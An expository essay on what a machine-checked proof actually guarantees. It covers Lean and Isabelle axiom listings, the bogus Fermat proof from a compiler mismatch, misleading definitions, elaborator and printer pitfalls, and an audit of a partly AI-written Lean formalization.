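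The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026 works the same way. Trail of Bits found the error, in Lean's low-level function for slicing strings, while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. For a one-byte slice at an astronomically large position, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. The proof uses this mismatch to derive that the string "a truly marvelous proof" equals the empty string, a contradiction from which Fermat's Last Theorem follows.

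Here the kernel correctly derived the theorem from a false axiom. The blue check marks appeared as usual, but the axiom listing showed the problem. Besides the three standard axioms, Trail of Bits found a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`, which records the native evaluation.

Until early 2026 the extra entry would have been less informative, because all native evaluations shared the axioms `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.trustCompiler`. Both are trivial as formulas. `trustCompiler` is just the statement True, and `ofReduceBool` is the statement that a result obtained with `reduceBool` also holds without it. But the kernel evaluated `reduceBool` by running compiled code, so the axioms marked proofs that relied on this. Their names can mislead. Hanson (2026), in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow Lean.trustCompiler?*, noticed that a daily check of Mathlib permits `trustCompiler`,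 but the check would still catch a proof by `native_decide` because it doesn't permit `ofReduceBool`.

Carneiro (2025), in *ofReduceBool and all that*, complained that the shared axiom was almost useless except for confirming that it was absent. Anyone can add replacement code, so accepting the axiom meant trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler". Lean's tactic `bv_decide`, for example, proves facts about fixed-length binary numbers by running code that experts have examined, but in the listing it looked the same as a calculation with code that nobody had examined.

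*Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced the change in February, and it took effect in Lean 4.29.0. The tactic now runs the calculation itself and adds a separate axiom asserting the result. Readers can print each axiom to see what the compiled code is supposed to have established. Independent checkers can also check the rest of the proof. They couldn't when the kernel called the compiler, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. The compiler is still in the trusted base, but a sceptic now has an explicit list of formulas to recompute with a different program.

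### The Morgan–Mullen conjecture: an audit

In *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture*, Hellwig (2026) proves a 1996 conjecture about finite fields, which are finite number systems that allow division. For every prime power q and every n ≥ 1, there is a field with qⁿ elements that contains a field with q elements. An element w of the larger field is primitive if its powers include every nonzero element. It is normal if w, its q-th power, the q-th power of that, and so on form a basis of the larger field over the smaller one, and completely normal if the analogous condition also holds over every field in between. Morgan and Mullen conjectured that the larger field always contains an element that is both primitive and completely normal.

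AI models generated Hellwig's arguments under his direction, and they wrote the entire Lean formalization. He checked the argument in the paper by hand but did not read most of the Lean code. The axiom listing is therefore an important part of the evidence. It contains the three standard axioms and four more:

| Entry | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|
| `garefalakis_kapetanakis` | a published proof of the conjecture for n ≤ q, and its translation into Lean |
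| `rosser_schoenfeld_psi` | a published bound on the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to x, and its translation into Lean |
| `Lean.ofReduceBool` | that 25 programs, when Lean runs them outside the kernel, return what their definitions say |
| `Lean.trustCompiler` | nothing beyond the previous entry |

The theorem behind the first entry covers every case with n ≤ q, so Hellwig's Lean proof provides new evidence only for n > q. The theorem's published proof relies on a computer calculation, an earlier theorem about special cases, and 13 examples that Morgan and Mullen had found. The listing includes none of these dependencies, only a single name for the whole result.

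If the Lean version of this result had omitted the condition n ≤ q, the axiom would have been the conjecture itself, and the main theorem would have followed in one line. The axiom's name in the listing would have been the same. Hellwig checked by hand that both cited results are stated correctly. He could have made them hypotheses of the main theorem instead of axioms, which would have shown them in its statement but made it much longer.

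If either of these two axioms is false, it is also inconsistent with the rest of Lean. A counterexample would be a particular field or a particular x, and a finite calculation could in principle confirm it. But that calculation might be far too large to carry out, so the inconsistency could go unnoticed.

The 25 programs carry out the large calculations in the proof. For each one, the kernel has checked a proof that if the program returns `true`, a certain mathematical statement holds. The reader therefore has to trust that Lean runs the programs correctly, but not that the AI models wrote them correctly. This is an advantage over an ordinary program. Fichte and Szeider tested a widely available checker with no such proof, and it reported a wrong count for 7 of 91 inputs.

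Hellwig's project uses the older mechanism for native evaluation, so its list of axioms shows two names instead of the 25 separate calculations. A separate audit file lists the programs and confirms that they contain no project code with a handwritten replacement marked `implemented_by` or `extern`. The programs still use Lean's built-in replacements, such as those for arithmetic on large numbers. Carneiro mentions another way to substitute code, the attribute `csimp`, which is not in Hellwig's description of the audit. In an honest project `csimp` matters less, because it normally requires a proof that the old and new functions are equal.

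Hellwig also ran the same calculations in Python, and AI models reproduced them with separately written code. An error in Lean's compiler could have led Lean to accept a false theorem only if it produced a wrong answer that matched all of these results. This is unlikely, although the Lean proof alone does not rule it out.

Other theorems in the project depend on fewer assumptions. Hellwig's lower bound for the number of completely normal elements does not use the result for n ≤ q and needs only 6 of the 25 programs. One inequality comparing the number of primitive completely normal elements with its expected value needs only the three standard axioms.

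## Definitions: why the kernel cannot tell a right one from a wrong one

A theorem with true axioms and a valid proof can still mislead readers if one of its definitions is wrong. Hellwig's theorem about primitive elements, for example, would be about something else if his files defined "primitive" incorrectly.

A definition in Lean has a name, a type and a body. Here is an attempt to define prime numbers, in which `∣` means "divides" and `∨` means "or":

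```
def MyPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n
```

The kernel checks that the name is unused, computes the type of the body, and confirms that the body is a proposition for every natural number n, as the first line requires. It then accepts the definition. But 1 satisfies the condition, since its only divisor is 1, and mathematicians don't count 1 as prime, partly because 6 would then have the prime factorizations 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on.

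The kernel can't detect this mistake because a definition, unlike a proof, has no statement to be checked against. The only clue to the author's intent is the name, which has no effect on the logic. Taken by itself, `MyPrime` correctly defines the property of being prime or equal to 1.

### Why a definition adds no new facts

An ordinary definition can't make every statement provable the way a single bad axiom can. *Safety and conservativity of definitions in HOL and Isabelle/HOL* (Kunčar and Popescu, 2018) describes definitions as a kind of abbreviation, which one should in principle be able to compile away. Suppose we define a new name c as b, and t is a proof of a statement φ that doesn't mention c. If we replace c with b everywhere in t, every step is still correct, because the only special thing a proof can do with c is exchange it for b, and that step now exchanges b for b. The result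 is a proof of φ that doesn't need the definition.

An extension of a logic is conservative if it proves no new statements in the old language. `False` belongs to the old language, so a conservative extension of a consistent logic is also consistent. The number of definitions in a library makes no difference, since one could remove them one at a time, starting with the latest.

This guarantee does not cover statements that mention c. For example, `MyPrime 1` is a theorem, while Mathlib proves that 1 is not prime. These results don't conflict, because once its definition is expanded, `MyPrime 1` means only that every divisor of 1 equals 1. A definition therefore determines which fact a sentence expresses, without adding any new facts.

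### Definitions that are more than abbreviations

The replacement argument works only if b does not contain c. If a proof assistant let someone define a proposition c as "not c", then c would be true exactly when it was false, and False would follow. Developers block obvious circular definitions like this one, but others are hard to spot. According to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), an early version of the HOL system accepted definitions that led to contradictions, and Steven Obua later found that Isabelle did too.

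Isabelle's trouble came from overloading, which lets one constant have separate definitions for different types, as + has for natural numbers and for real numbers. Kunčar and Popescu found circles that pass through the definition of a type. In their example, `cc` starts out as a constant without a definition, and the user then

1. defines a new type TT whose elements are True and the truth value `cc`, and
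2. defines the truth value `cc` as False if TT has exactly one element, and as True otherwise.

If TT has exactly one element, `cc` is False, so TT has the two elements True and False. If TT has more than one element, `cc` is True, so True is the only element of TT. Both cases are impossible, so False follows. Isabelle2014 accepted these definitions. The web page *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* gives the complete proof of False and a patch for Isabelle2014 that blocks the proof. Popescu later wrote on the Isabelle mailing list that Isabelle 2016 rejects the example.

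Every inference in that proof of False was correct. The error was in the code that decides which definitions to allow, so this code belongs in the trusted base along with the code that checks proofs. Kunčar and Popescu designed stricter checks and proved that these checks ensure consistency. *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020) describes a machine-checked version of their model construction that corrects the original in a few places.

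Overloading also complicates conservativity. A statement about TT can depend on `cc` without mentioning it, because `cc` determines how many elements TT has. The theorem in *Conservative Definitions for HOL with Overloading* therefore applies only to statements that do not depend on the new symbols.

Lean's inductive types are not abbreviations at all, because each declaration adds new constants and rules. The HOL systems need an axiom to guarantee that an infinite type exists, whereas in Lean the declaration of ℕ supplies one. Such declarations can therefore be as dangerous as axioms. Consider this one:

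```
inductive Bad
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad
```

If Lean accepted it, False would follow in three steps:

1. Every x of type `Bad` has the form `mk f`, where f is a function from `Bad` to `False`. Applying f to x gives a proof of `False`, so there is a function g from `Bad` to `False`.
2. Then `mk g` is an element of `Bad`.
3. Applying g to `mk g` proves `False`.

Lean's kernel rejects the declaration of `Bad` because `Bad` appears to the left of an arrow in the argument of its own constructor. The kernel therefore checks for definitions that would make the logic inconsistent, but it cannot detect one that merely describes the wrong thing.

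### The dependencies of a statement

A large formalization contains thousands of definitions, but a reader only has to worry about the dependencies of the statement, which are the definitions reached by unfolding it. These are the definitions of the names in the statement, then the definitions of the names in those, and so on.

Let S be the statement of a theorem and S* the formula obtained by unfolding S completely. If S does not depend on a definition d, the unfolding never reaches d, so replacing d with something entirely different leaves S* unchanged. The replacement might break the proof, but then the kernel would reject the proof. As long as the kernel accepts some proof of S, the theorem means what it meant before. If S does depend on d, the body of d is part of S*, so changing d changes the formula and may change its meaning.

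A definition used only inside a proof can't change what the theorem means, even if it is badly named or fails to capture the notion its author had in mind. If a proof about sums of squares uses `MyPrime`, the theorem is still about sums of squares, however `MyPrime` is defined. The claim that only the statement needs checking depends on this.

A false axiom in a proof can make the theorem false, so Lean's command `#print axioms` searches both the statement and the proof. A search for dependencies, however, can skip the proof and any proofs inside definitions. For example, an element of ℕ+ includes a proof that a number is positive, but Lean treats any two proofs that the number is positive as equal, so it doesn't matter which one is used.

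The S-two paper by Avigad and colleagues contains a definition that matters for one theorem and not for another. StarkWare uses algebraic constraints to certify that a program ran correctly on the Cairo virtual machine. A definition named `NextState` specifies when one machine state may follow another. The paper's main theorem is roughly that if the constraints hold, there is an execution in which every step satisfies `NextState`. Anyone who relies on this theorem has to trust that `NextState` describes the Cairo machine correctly.

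StarkWare's researchers had earlier also proved that certain machine code meets a high-level specification, such as validating a signature correctly, whenever its execution satisfies `NextState`. Combining the two kinds of theorem shows that the constraints imply the specification, and `NextState` no longer appears in the statement. Avigad and colleagues point out that it then doesn't matter what machine the reader has in mind, because the formal machine is only "a stepping stone".

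### Seven definitions, or several thousand

The definition of a Latin square that Fichte and Szeider used for their count is short enough to trace by hand. Here it is, followed by the simple statement that a Latin square of order 8 exists:

```
def IsLatin {n : ℕ} (L : Fin n → Fin n → Fin n) : Prop :=
  (∀ i, Function.Bijective (L i)) ∧
  ∀ j, Function.Bijective fun i => L i j

∃ L : Fin 8 → Fin 8 → Fin 8, IsLatin L
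```

L is a function that takes a row and a column and returns a symbol. Leaving out entries that come only from notation, the search finds the following:

| Name | Meaning | Other names it uses |
|---|---|---|
| `IsLatin L` | every row and every column of L is a bijection | `Bijective`, `Fin`, ∧ |
| `Bijective f` | f is injective and surjective | `Injective`, `Surjective`, ∧ |
| `Injective f` | if f(a) = f(b), then a = b | = |
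| `Surjective f` | for every b there is an a with f(a) = b | ∃, = |
| `Fin n` | the natural numbers below n | ℕ, < |
| m < n | m + 1 ≤ n | ≤, + |
| m + n | the result of counting up n times from m | ℕ |

The search ends at ℕ, ≤, =, ∧ and ∃, which are basic inductive types in Lean. A reader can check the whole list in a few minutes and see that it matches the usual description of a Latin square.

Fichte and Szeider's actual theorem gives the number of such squares. Its statement also uses `Nat.card`, the number of elements of a type, which Mathlib defines through its theory of infinite cardinals, so the list becomes much longer. The statement does not depend on the logical formulas, circuits and certificates in the proof. The definitions of these objects affect whether the axioms that record the native evaluations are true, but not what the theorem means.

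Some notions take thousands of lines to define. Peter Scholze introduced perfectoid spaces in 2012, and Buzzard, Commelin and Massot defined them in Lean in *Formalising perfectoid spaces* (2019). The last step of the definition is short. Roughly, a space is perfectoid if every point lies in an open region that looks like the "adic spectrum" of a perfectoid ring. But defining an adic spectrum requires completions of topological rings, valuations, sheaves and many theorems about them. *What is the point of computers?* (2021) says the work took around 16,000 lines of code and eight months, and describes it as a formalization of the single line "let X be a perfectoid space". It adds that a full definition for human readers might also take several thousand lines.

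Fermat's Last Theorem has a short statement and a very long proof. A theorem about perfectoid spaces could have a one-line proof but a statement that hardly anyone could check by reading the definitions it depends on.

### A power operation that makes Fermat's theorem trivial

Short statements are not automatically safe either. Ericson (2023), in *Will FLT be formalized soon?*, suggested that mathematicians would have accepted Wiles's proof immediately if he had written it in Lean. Jireh Loreaux replied with a file that amounts to this:

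```
@[default_instance 500000]
instance foo : Pow ℕ ℕ where
  pow _ _ := 1

theorem fermat (x y z n : ℕ)
    (_ : 0 < x) (_ : 0 < y) (_ : 0 < z) (_ : 2 < n) :
    x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n := fun.
```

The first three lines make every power equal to 1, and the large number gives this definition such a high priority that the elaborator chooses it for `^`. The conclusion therefore unfolds to 1 + 1 ≠ 1. The proof `fun.` is complete because there are no cases in which 2 = 1 could hold, and it never uses the four hypotheses. Conservativity holds, since the file proves nothing about ordinary arithmetic except that 2 is not 1. Every independent checker should accept the proof. Only a search of the statement's dependencies would reveal `foo`, and Loreaux joked that a cheat could hide it in 500 files of code.

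This can also happen by accident. In the same discussion, Kyle Miller recalled that Kevin Buzzard had posted Fermat's Last Theorem online as a joke puzzle. Lean's developers had just moved the power operation on natural numbers out of the core system and into Mathlib, so the posted statement no longer meant what was intended. Miller solved the puzzle by supplying his own power operation.

### Division by zero and subtraction below zero

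In Lean and the HOL systems, every function must return a value for every input of the right type, so x/0 must have a value. Most libraries choose 0. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, defends this choice as convenient. Laws such as (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z then hold without the condition that z is not 0, because both sides are 0 when z is. Some laws, such as x/x = 1, still need a condition.

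He also gives the conservativity argument that theorems whose statements don't mention division are safe, since the odd definition is used only inside their proofs. A theorem that does mention division is correct for the library's function, and readers have to interpret it that way. For example, no real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 in ordinary mathematics, but Lean can prove that 0 does. The risk is greatest when someone asks for an object with a certain property, because a prover may find one that has the property only under the library's convention.

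Subtraction on natural numbers is more treacherous. ℕ has no negative numbers, so Lean defines a − b as 0 when b is greater than a. In Ericson's thread, Oliver Nash posted a one-line proof of

12³ − (10³ + 9³) = 0.

In Lean, 12³ − (10³ + 9³) = 0 over ℕ, even though 12³ is 1,728 and 10³ + 9³ is 1,729, because subtraction on ℕ gives 0 whenever the ordinary result would be negative. So over ℕ, zⁿ − (xⁿ + yⁿ) = 0 means only that zⁿ is at most xⁿ + yⁿ, whereas over the integers it means the two are equal. Someone who wrote Fermat's Last Theorem over ℕ as "zⁿ − (xⁿ + yⁿ) is never 0" would therefore have written a false statement, even though `+`, `−` and `^` all have their standard library definitions.

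One can avoid such values by making division take a third input, a proof that the divisor isn't 0. According to Paulson, de Bruijn pioneered this in Automath, but it means users must supply a proof every time they divide. Another option is to leave the value unknown. Some systems do this for descriptions that nothing fits, and all such descriptions of a natural number refer to the same unknown number. In those systems, the smallest even prime greater than 2 therefore equals the smallest exponent for which Fermat's Last Theorem fails. Paulson thinks people should stop worrying about these values. That is reasonable advice for someone writing proofs, but a person reading a statement still has to ask whether the convention applies for any values of the variables.

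### A structure with no examples

Mathematicians define a metric space as a set with a distance between any two points that meets a few conditions. One of them is the triangle inequality, by which a detour through y is never shorter than the direct route from x to z. Suppose someone types `<` instead of `≤` in the last line:

```
structure MyMetric (X : Type) where
  dist : X → X → ℝ
  self : ∀ x, dist x x = 0
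  sep  : ∀ x y, dist x y = 0 → x = y
  symm : ∀ x y, dist x y = dist y x
  tri  : ∀ x y z, dist x z < dist x y + dist y z
```

The kernel accepts this definition because every line is a well-formed condition. But setting x, y and z to the same point in the last condition gives 0 < 0 + 0, which is false, so no set with at least one point can have such a distance.

Every theorem about the points of these spaces is now true. One can prove that any such space containing a point has exactly 17 points, and also that it has infinitely many. Logicians call such theorems vacuous. Like a theorem that assumes 1 = 2, they are correct but nobody can apply them. An author proving familiar facts about metric spaces might notice only that the proofs are surprisingly easy. Automated provers are good at finding contradictory assumptions, so they may return a proof that uses only the contradiction.

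Someone would find the error when they tried to show that the real numbers, with the usual distance, satisfy the definition. The distance from 0 to 2 would have to be smaller than the distance from 0 to 1 plus the distance from 1 to 2, but the two are equal.

An example helps to check a definition only if it isn't degenerate. Buzzard and colleagues had only one example of a perfectoid space, the empty one. The empty set satisfies the definition because it has no points that could violate any of the conditions. Even this example took some work, but it doesn't rule out a mistake in the definition that excludes every non-empty perfectoid space. They were open about this limitation and expected non-trivial examples to be harder.

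### How people test definitions

Nobody can prove that a definition matches an informal idea, because an informal idea isn't a formula. In a talk that *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) discusses, Johan Commelin warned that definitions may trivialize a proof through malice or accident. With Adam Topaz, he led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which formalized a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Scholze in Lean and finished in July 2022. The theorem is that certain objects called Ext groups are all zero:

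Extⁱ(ℳ(S), V) = 0 for all i ≥ 1.

ℳ(S) is a space of measures on S, and V is a kind of vector space with a notion of size. The theorem's statement depends on several thousand definitions. If the team had defined every Ext group as zero, the theorem would have been trivial to prove, and they joked afterwards that they could have done this by mistake.

Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, recommend judging definitions by inference to the best explanation. If Lean's `Ext` has the properties that mathematicians expect of Ext groups, the best explanation is that the definition is right. The Liquid Tensor Experiment team collected such properties in a folder of examples, which the Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* explains file by file. Reading these examples takes far less effort than reading thousands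 of definitions.

The simplest way to test a definition is to prove some familiar laws about it, but a wrong definition can pass this test. The fake power operation satisfies x⁰ = 1, xᵐ⁺ⁿ = xᵐxⁿ, (xᵐ)ⁿ = xᵐⁿ and (xy)ⁿ = xⁿyⁿ, since both sides are always 1. Someone who tested `^` with the laws of exponents from a school textbook might well have approved it. It fails the law x¹ = x. Avigad and colleagues suggest showing that a definition has all the expected properties, not just some of them.

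A uniqueness theorem shows that a list of properties is long enough to determine the operation being defined. Suppose an operation satisfies x⁰ = 1, x¹ = x and xᵐ⁺ⁿ = xᵐxⁿ. Then xⁿ⁺¹ = xⁿ · x, so its value at n determines its value at n + 1, and by induction only one operation has these properties. Anyone who accepts the three laws can therefore trust a definition proved to satisfy them without reading it.

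The Liquid Tensor Experiment tests the real numbers in this way. Mathematicians construct them in several ways, and Baanen (2025), in *Redoing definitions in the Lean Mathematical Library*, notes that formalizing them on a computer requires picking one. The example file shows that Lean's real numbers are an ordered field in which every non-empty set with an upper bound has a least one. It also shows that every such field is isomorphic to the real numbers in exactly one way. Both results are necessary. Without the first, the conditions might be contradictory, which would make the second vacuously true. The test is about as strong as a test can be, although a reader still has to trust the definition of an ordered field, which is much shorter than that of the real numbers.

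For Ext, the team proved a similar uniqueness property, called universality, and did one calculation. Ext¹(A, B) describes the ways to build a larger group that contains B and gives A when divided by B. The team showed that Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is a copy of ℤ/n, the integers modulo n. When n is 2, this gives the two expected possibilities, ℤ/4 and ℤ/2 × ℤ/2. A definition that made Ext always zero would give only one possibility.

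The two tests complement each other. The calculation is easy to understand, but it concerns ordinary abelian groups, while the main theorem is about "condensed" ones, which Clausen and Scholze use in place of groups with a topology. Universality covers both kinds, but stating it requires the notion of a δ-functor. Mathlib lacked that definition, so the team had to write it too, and a mistake in it could have weakened the test. The calculation avoids this risk because it doesn't mention δ-functors.

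Neither would reveal a mistake that made every condensed abelian group zero. All their Ext groups would then correctly be zero, and universality would still hold. The Lean community's explanation lists this as a possible pitfall. Other examples rule it out. The team showed that the infinite sequences whose p-th powers have a finite sum form a space of the kind V stands for. They also showed that the condensed group of V assigns to each S the continuous functions from S to V. If S is a single point, these functions form a copy of V, which is nonzero when V is the space of sequences.

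Worked examples can also improve a definition. The definition of a perfectoid space uses Huber pairs, each consisting of a topological ring and a suitable open subring. Buzzard and colleagues tested their definition of a Huber pair on the standard example, the p-adic numbers and p-adic integers. It was too rigid, because Mathlib treats the p-adic integers as a separate type, not as a subset of the p-adic numbers. They changed the definition to allow for this.

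Proving that two definitions agree catches any slip that only one contains. The Liquid Tensor Experiment built ℳ(S) by an elaborate limit construction, then proved that the result matches a more familiar description in terms of Radon measures. If the same person writes both definitions, though, both may contain the same misunderstanding. A proof that two definitions agree also lets people apply results about one to the other. *Statistical theory in the age of machine-assisted mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) notes that Mathlib's dominated convergence theorem is about the integral as Mathlib defines it, so a statistician who means a different integral must connect the two before using the theorem.

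The perfectoid project lacked two comparisons of this kind. The topology of an adic spectrum has two definitions, and a theorem in the literature shows that they agree. Buzzard and colleagues used the more convenient definition without formalizing that theorem, which they thought would take months. For the same reason, they had to define the functions on the space in a non-standard way. Both choices are probably fine, but the evidence for them is on paper, where the kernel can't check it.

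Finally, people trust definitions that a library uses heavily. If Mathlib's real numbers were wrong, someone would presumably have failed to prove a well-known theorem of analysis by now. Someone using `MyPrime` would soon have failed to prove unique factorization. But people must also apply the theorems to examples they already understand, since they could prove any number of theorems about `MyMetric`. Heavy use provides little evidence about rarely used inputs, such as division by 0, and no evidence about a definition that someone wrote last week for a single project.

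Commelin and Topaz add that accidental trivialities are rare, because an honest mathematician who writes a formal proof has a mental picture of the objects and would notice if they behaved strangely. This argument is persuasive for the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which people wrote by hand, but less so for Hellwig's project, whose AI-written code is largely unread.

Tests also protect a definition against later changes. Lean rechecks the example files whenever someone rebuilds them, so a change that broke a tested property would produce an error. During the Liquid Tensor Experiment, the team rewrote `Ext` to cover complexes (sequences of objects) as well as single objects. Proofs that relied only on its stated properties still worked, and Lean flagged the ones that had relied on details of the old version.

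## From the text a person reads to the formula the kernel checks

A person checks a theorem's statement and its definitions by reading their text. The kernel instead receives a formula that the elaborator has built from that text. Even if every definition in the library is right, the formula may not mean what the reader thinks the text means.

Here is a line of Lean for the Archimedean property, by which no real number is larger than all the natural numbers:

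```
∀ x : ℝ, ∃ n : ℕ, x < n
```

Leaving out some bookkeeping about universes, the kernel receives this:

```
∀ x : Real, @Exists Nat (fun n : Nat =>
  @LT.lt Real Real.instLT x
    (@Nat.cast Real Real.instNatCast n))
```

It is more than four times as long, because the elaborator has

- expanded the notation, so that `<` becomes `LT.lt` and `∃` becomes `Exists` applied to a function of n,
- fixed the scope of n, which runs to the end of the line,
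- supplied implicit arguments, which are inputs that users may leave out, such as the `Nat` after `Exists`,
- looked up type class instances, which are the operations registered for each type, and found `Real.instLT`, the usual order on the real numbers, and
- inserted a coercion, `Nat.cast`, which turns the natural number n into a real number so that Lean can compare it with x.

### Ordinary lines with unexpected meanings

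Mathematicians usually use the letter n for a whole number, so someone might leave out `: ℕ` and write `∀ x : ℝ, ∃ n, x < n`. But variable names have no meaning in Lean. Because the line compares n with a real number, the elaborator makes n real too. The theorem now says that every real number is smaller than some other real number, which is trivial because x + 1 is always larger than x. Lean's editor displays the intended theorem and the trivial one like this:

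```
∀ (x : ℝ), ∃ n, x < ↑n
∀ (x : ℝ), ∃ n, x < n
```

The arrow stands for the coercion and is the only visible difference, because Lean's default display leaves out the type of n in both cases. The position of an arrow also matters. If a and b are the natural numbers 1 and 2, then ↑(a − b) is 0 but ↑a − ↑b is −1.

A quantifier's scope can also differ from what the writer intended. Suppose someone writes `∃ n : ℕ, 5 < n → False` to mean that if some natural number is greater than 5, then False follows, which is a false claim. Lean extends the scope of n as far right as possible, so the formula actually means that there is a natural number n for which 5 < n implies False. This is true, since n = 0 is an example.

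The next line looks absurd, but Lean can prove it with Mathlib's standard definitions:

```
∀ x : ℝ, x ^ (1 / 2) = 1
```

The line states that x⁰ = 1 for every real number x, which is true, although it seems to say that every real number has the square root 1. Nothing in the line determines the type of 1/2, so the elaborator defaults to ℕ, where division rounds down and 1/2 equals 0. If the author writes `(1 / 2 : ℝ)` instead, the statement is false, as x = 4 shows. Every dependency of the original statement is standard, whereas Loreaux's fake power operation left an unfamiliar name among the dependencies.

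### Why the elaborator matters for the statement but not for the proof

Let σ be the text of a statement and π the text of its proof. Write elab for everything that happens to a text before it reaches the kernel, including parsing and running tactics. The kernel then checks

E ⊢ elab(π) : elab(σ)

Suppose a bug in the elaborator garbles the proof, so that elab(π) is not what the user intended. If elab(π) does not prove elab(σ), the kernel rejects it. If it does, the theorem has a valid proof, though not the one the user intended. Neither outcome can mislead anyone about the theorem, so the elaborator's handling of the proof is outside the trusted base.

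Now suppose the bug garbles the statement. If elab(π) proves the wrong formula elab(σ), the kernel accepts the proof, because it cannot compare elab(σ) with what the reader understands by σ. Anyone who relies on the text of a statement must trust the elaborator to translate it, and every definition it depends on, as they expect. They don't need the same trust for intermediate lemmas, because even if the elaborator gives a lemma an unintended meaning, later proofs can use only the formula the kernel checked.

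With a correct kernel, as Wiedijk notes, nobody can prove False even if the rest of the program has bugs. But that guarantee covers the formula False, not text that looks false. Lean accepts this file:

```
macro_rules | `($a ≠ $b) => `(True)
theorem oops : 2 ≠ 2 := trivial
```

The first line makes Lean replace anything of the form a ≠ b with True before elaborating it. The kernel then receives a proof of True and correctly accepts it.

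### Pollack's two questions

Pollack applies his distinction between a proof's validity and its meaning to some computer files that supposedly prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He asks "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" Running a checker can't settle the second question, because it is the informal question of whether a formula matches a claim in ordinary language.

Pollack says that to answer the informal question, a person must read the assumptions that the proof leaves open, the formal statement, and the definitions that the statement uses, directly or indirectly. The checker can print all three. He considers this reading no harder than the corresponding part of believing an ordinary proof, since readers of a journal article also have to work out what its theorem says.

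This plan depends on how the checker prints. A person reads a string of characters, while the checker works on a tree of symbols. Pollack argues that people who don't understand how the two are related can't believe anything the checker reports, however reliably it handles trees. He complains that discussions of LCF systems often overlook this and treat the kernel as the only critical part. He proposes an official syntax that is simple enough to explain formally and that the checker can both read and print. Users could still work in a more convenient notation.

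Lean's everyday syntax is far from this ideal, because any imported file can extend it. According to the Lean Language Reference, rechecking the stored proofs with the tool lean4checker is only meaningful if no imported library has changed what the statement means in this way. A verified checker has the same limitation. Nipkow and Roßkopf proved their Isabelle checker correct, but it starts from Isabelle's internal data. Users currently can't examine that data, so they have to trust the front end that produces it from a text file.

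People who apply Pollack's question to their own work don't always consider this the main danger. *The formal verification of the ctm approach to forcing* (2022) describes an Isabelle formalization of a method for proving that statements are independent of set theory. It calls the definitions leading up to the final result "the weakest link in the chain" and mentions the display of formulas only in a footnote. That ranking seems right for printing errors in honest projects, but beginners can easily write lines like `x ^ (1 / 2) = 1` without any printing error or dishonesty.

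### Pollack-inconsistency

In a 2012 paper, Wiedijk turned Pollack's concern into a property that people can test. Let print be the function that displays a formula as text, and let parse be the function that turns text back into a formula, including elaboration. Ideally, every formula S should survive the round trip:

parse(print(S)) = S

Roughly, a system is Pollack-inconsistent if it can print theorems as text that parses back to formulas from which False follows. The kernel of such a system may be sound, but a user who believes the printed text would think the system had proved something false.

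Thomas Hales gives a harmless example in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013). For any number t there is a larger number, so ∃n. t < n is a theorem, and one may replace t with any other variable. Some proof assistants allow a variable's name to be any sequence of characters, including "n<0 ∧ 0". With that variable in place of t, the display is

∃n. n<0 ∧ 0<n

A reader would take this to mean that some number is both less than 0 and greater than 0. The actual theorem is still that some number is larger than a variable with a strange name.

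Definitions that change during a session can have a similar effect. *Stateless HOL* (Wiedijk, 2011) modifies HOL Light so that users can undo a definition. A user can define X as 0, undo this, and define X as 1, after which the theorems X = 0 and X = 1 both exist. In ordinary HOL Light this would lead to 0 = 1, but the modified system identifies each constant by its name and definition, so the kernel treats the two Xs as different constants. If the system displays only their names, the two theorems appear to contradict each other. Parsing the text "X = 0" at this point would give the false formula 1 = 0. A printer could prevent this confusion by marking constants whose definitions are out of date.

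A less contrived problem arises when the system prints a theorem without its types. If a type has only one element, then x = y is a theorem for all x and y of that type. If this is printed as just "x = y", Isabelle will parse it using the most general type that fits. But if x = y held for every type, 0 would equal 1.

A printer therefore has to include enough type annotations to make the text unambiguous, but too many make it unreadable. Isabelle has an algorithm for this by Smolka and Blanchette. It starts with an annotation on every part of the formula and removes them one at a time, as long as the remaining ones still determine all the types. Finding the best possible set of annotations is NP-hard, so no fast method is known, and the algorithm instead stops when it can't remove any more.

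Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026), in *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, found a mistake in Isabelle's code for printing formulas. Isabelle2025-2 could print a pair of constants of the same unspecified type as (c, d). Isabelle gives c and d unrelated types when it parses this text, so the result is a more general formula than the original. They corrected the code and had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, write machine-checked proofs that a simplified version of the algorithm is correct. The simplified version leaves out the optimizations, one of which contained the mistake, so the proofs don't yet rule out another error of this kind.

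In a post to the Isabelle mailing list, Kubota quotes Wiedijk's description of the property as "a system being able to correctly parse formulas that it printed itself". According to the post, Wiedijk examined HOL Light, Isabelle and other systems, and tested HOL Light's parser and printer especially hard.

Passing the round-trip test doesn't guarantee that people will read the display correctly. A system that printed "true" as "false" and also parsed "false" as "true" would pass. The formula `x ^ (1 / 2) = 1` also passes, because Lean displays it exactly as the author typed it, and parsing the display gives the same formula. The test compares the system's printer with its own parser, and here both treat 1/2 as a natural number, while a reader would take it to mean one half.

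### Auditing the proof of the Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more of space than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. Hales led a project called Flyspeck that completed a formal proof in 2014, mostly in HOL Light. In that system's notation, the final statement is

```
!V. packing V
    ==> (?c. !r. &1 <= r
             ==> &(CARD (V INTER ball (vec 0, r)))
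                 <= pi * r pow 3 / sqrt (&18) + c * r pow 2)
```

The symbol `!` means "for all", `?` means "there exists", and `&` converts a natural number to a real number. V is the set of centres of balls of radius 1, and `packing V` means that any two different centres are at least 2 apart. The theorem bounds the number of centres within distance r of the origin by πr³/√18, plus an error term for the boundary that grows only like r².

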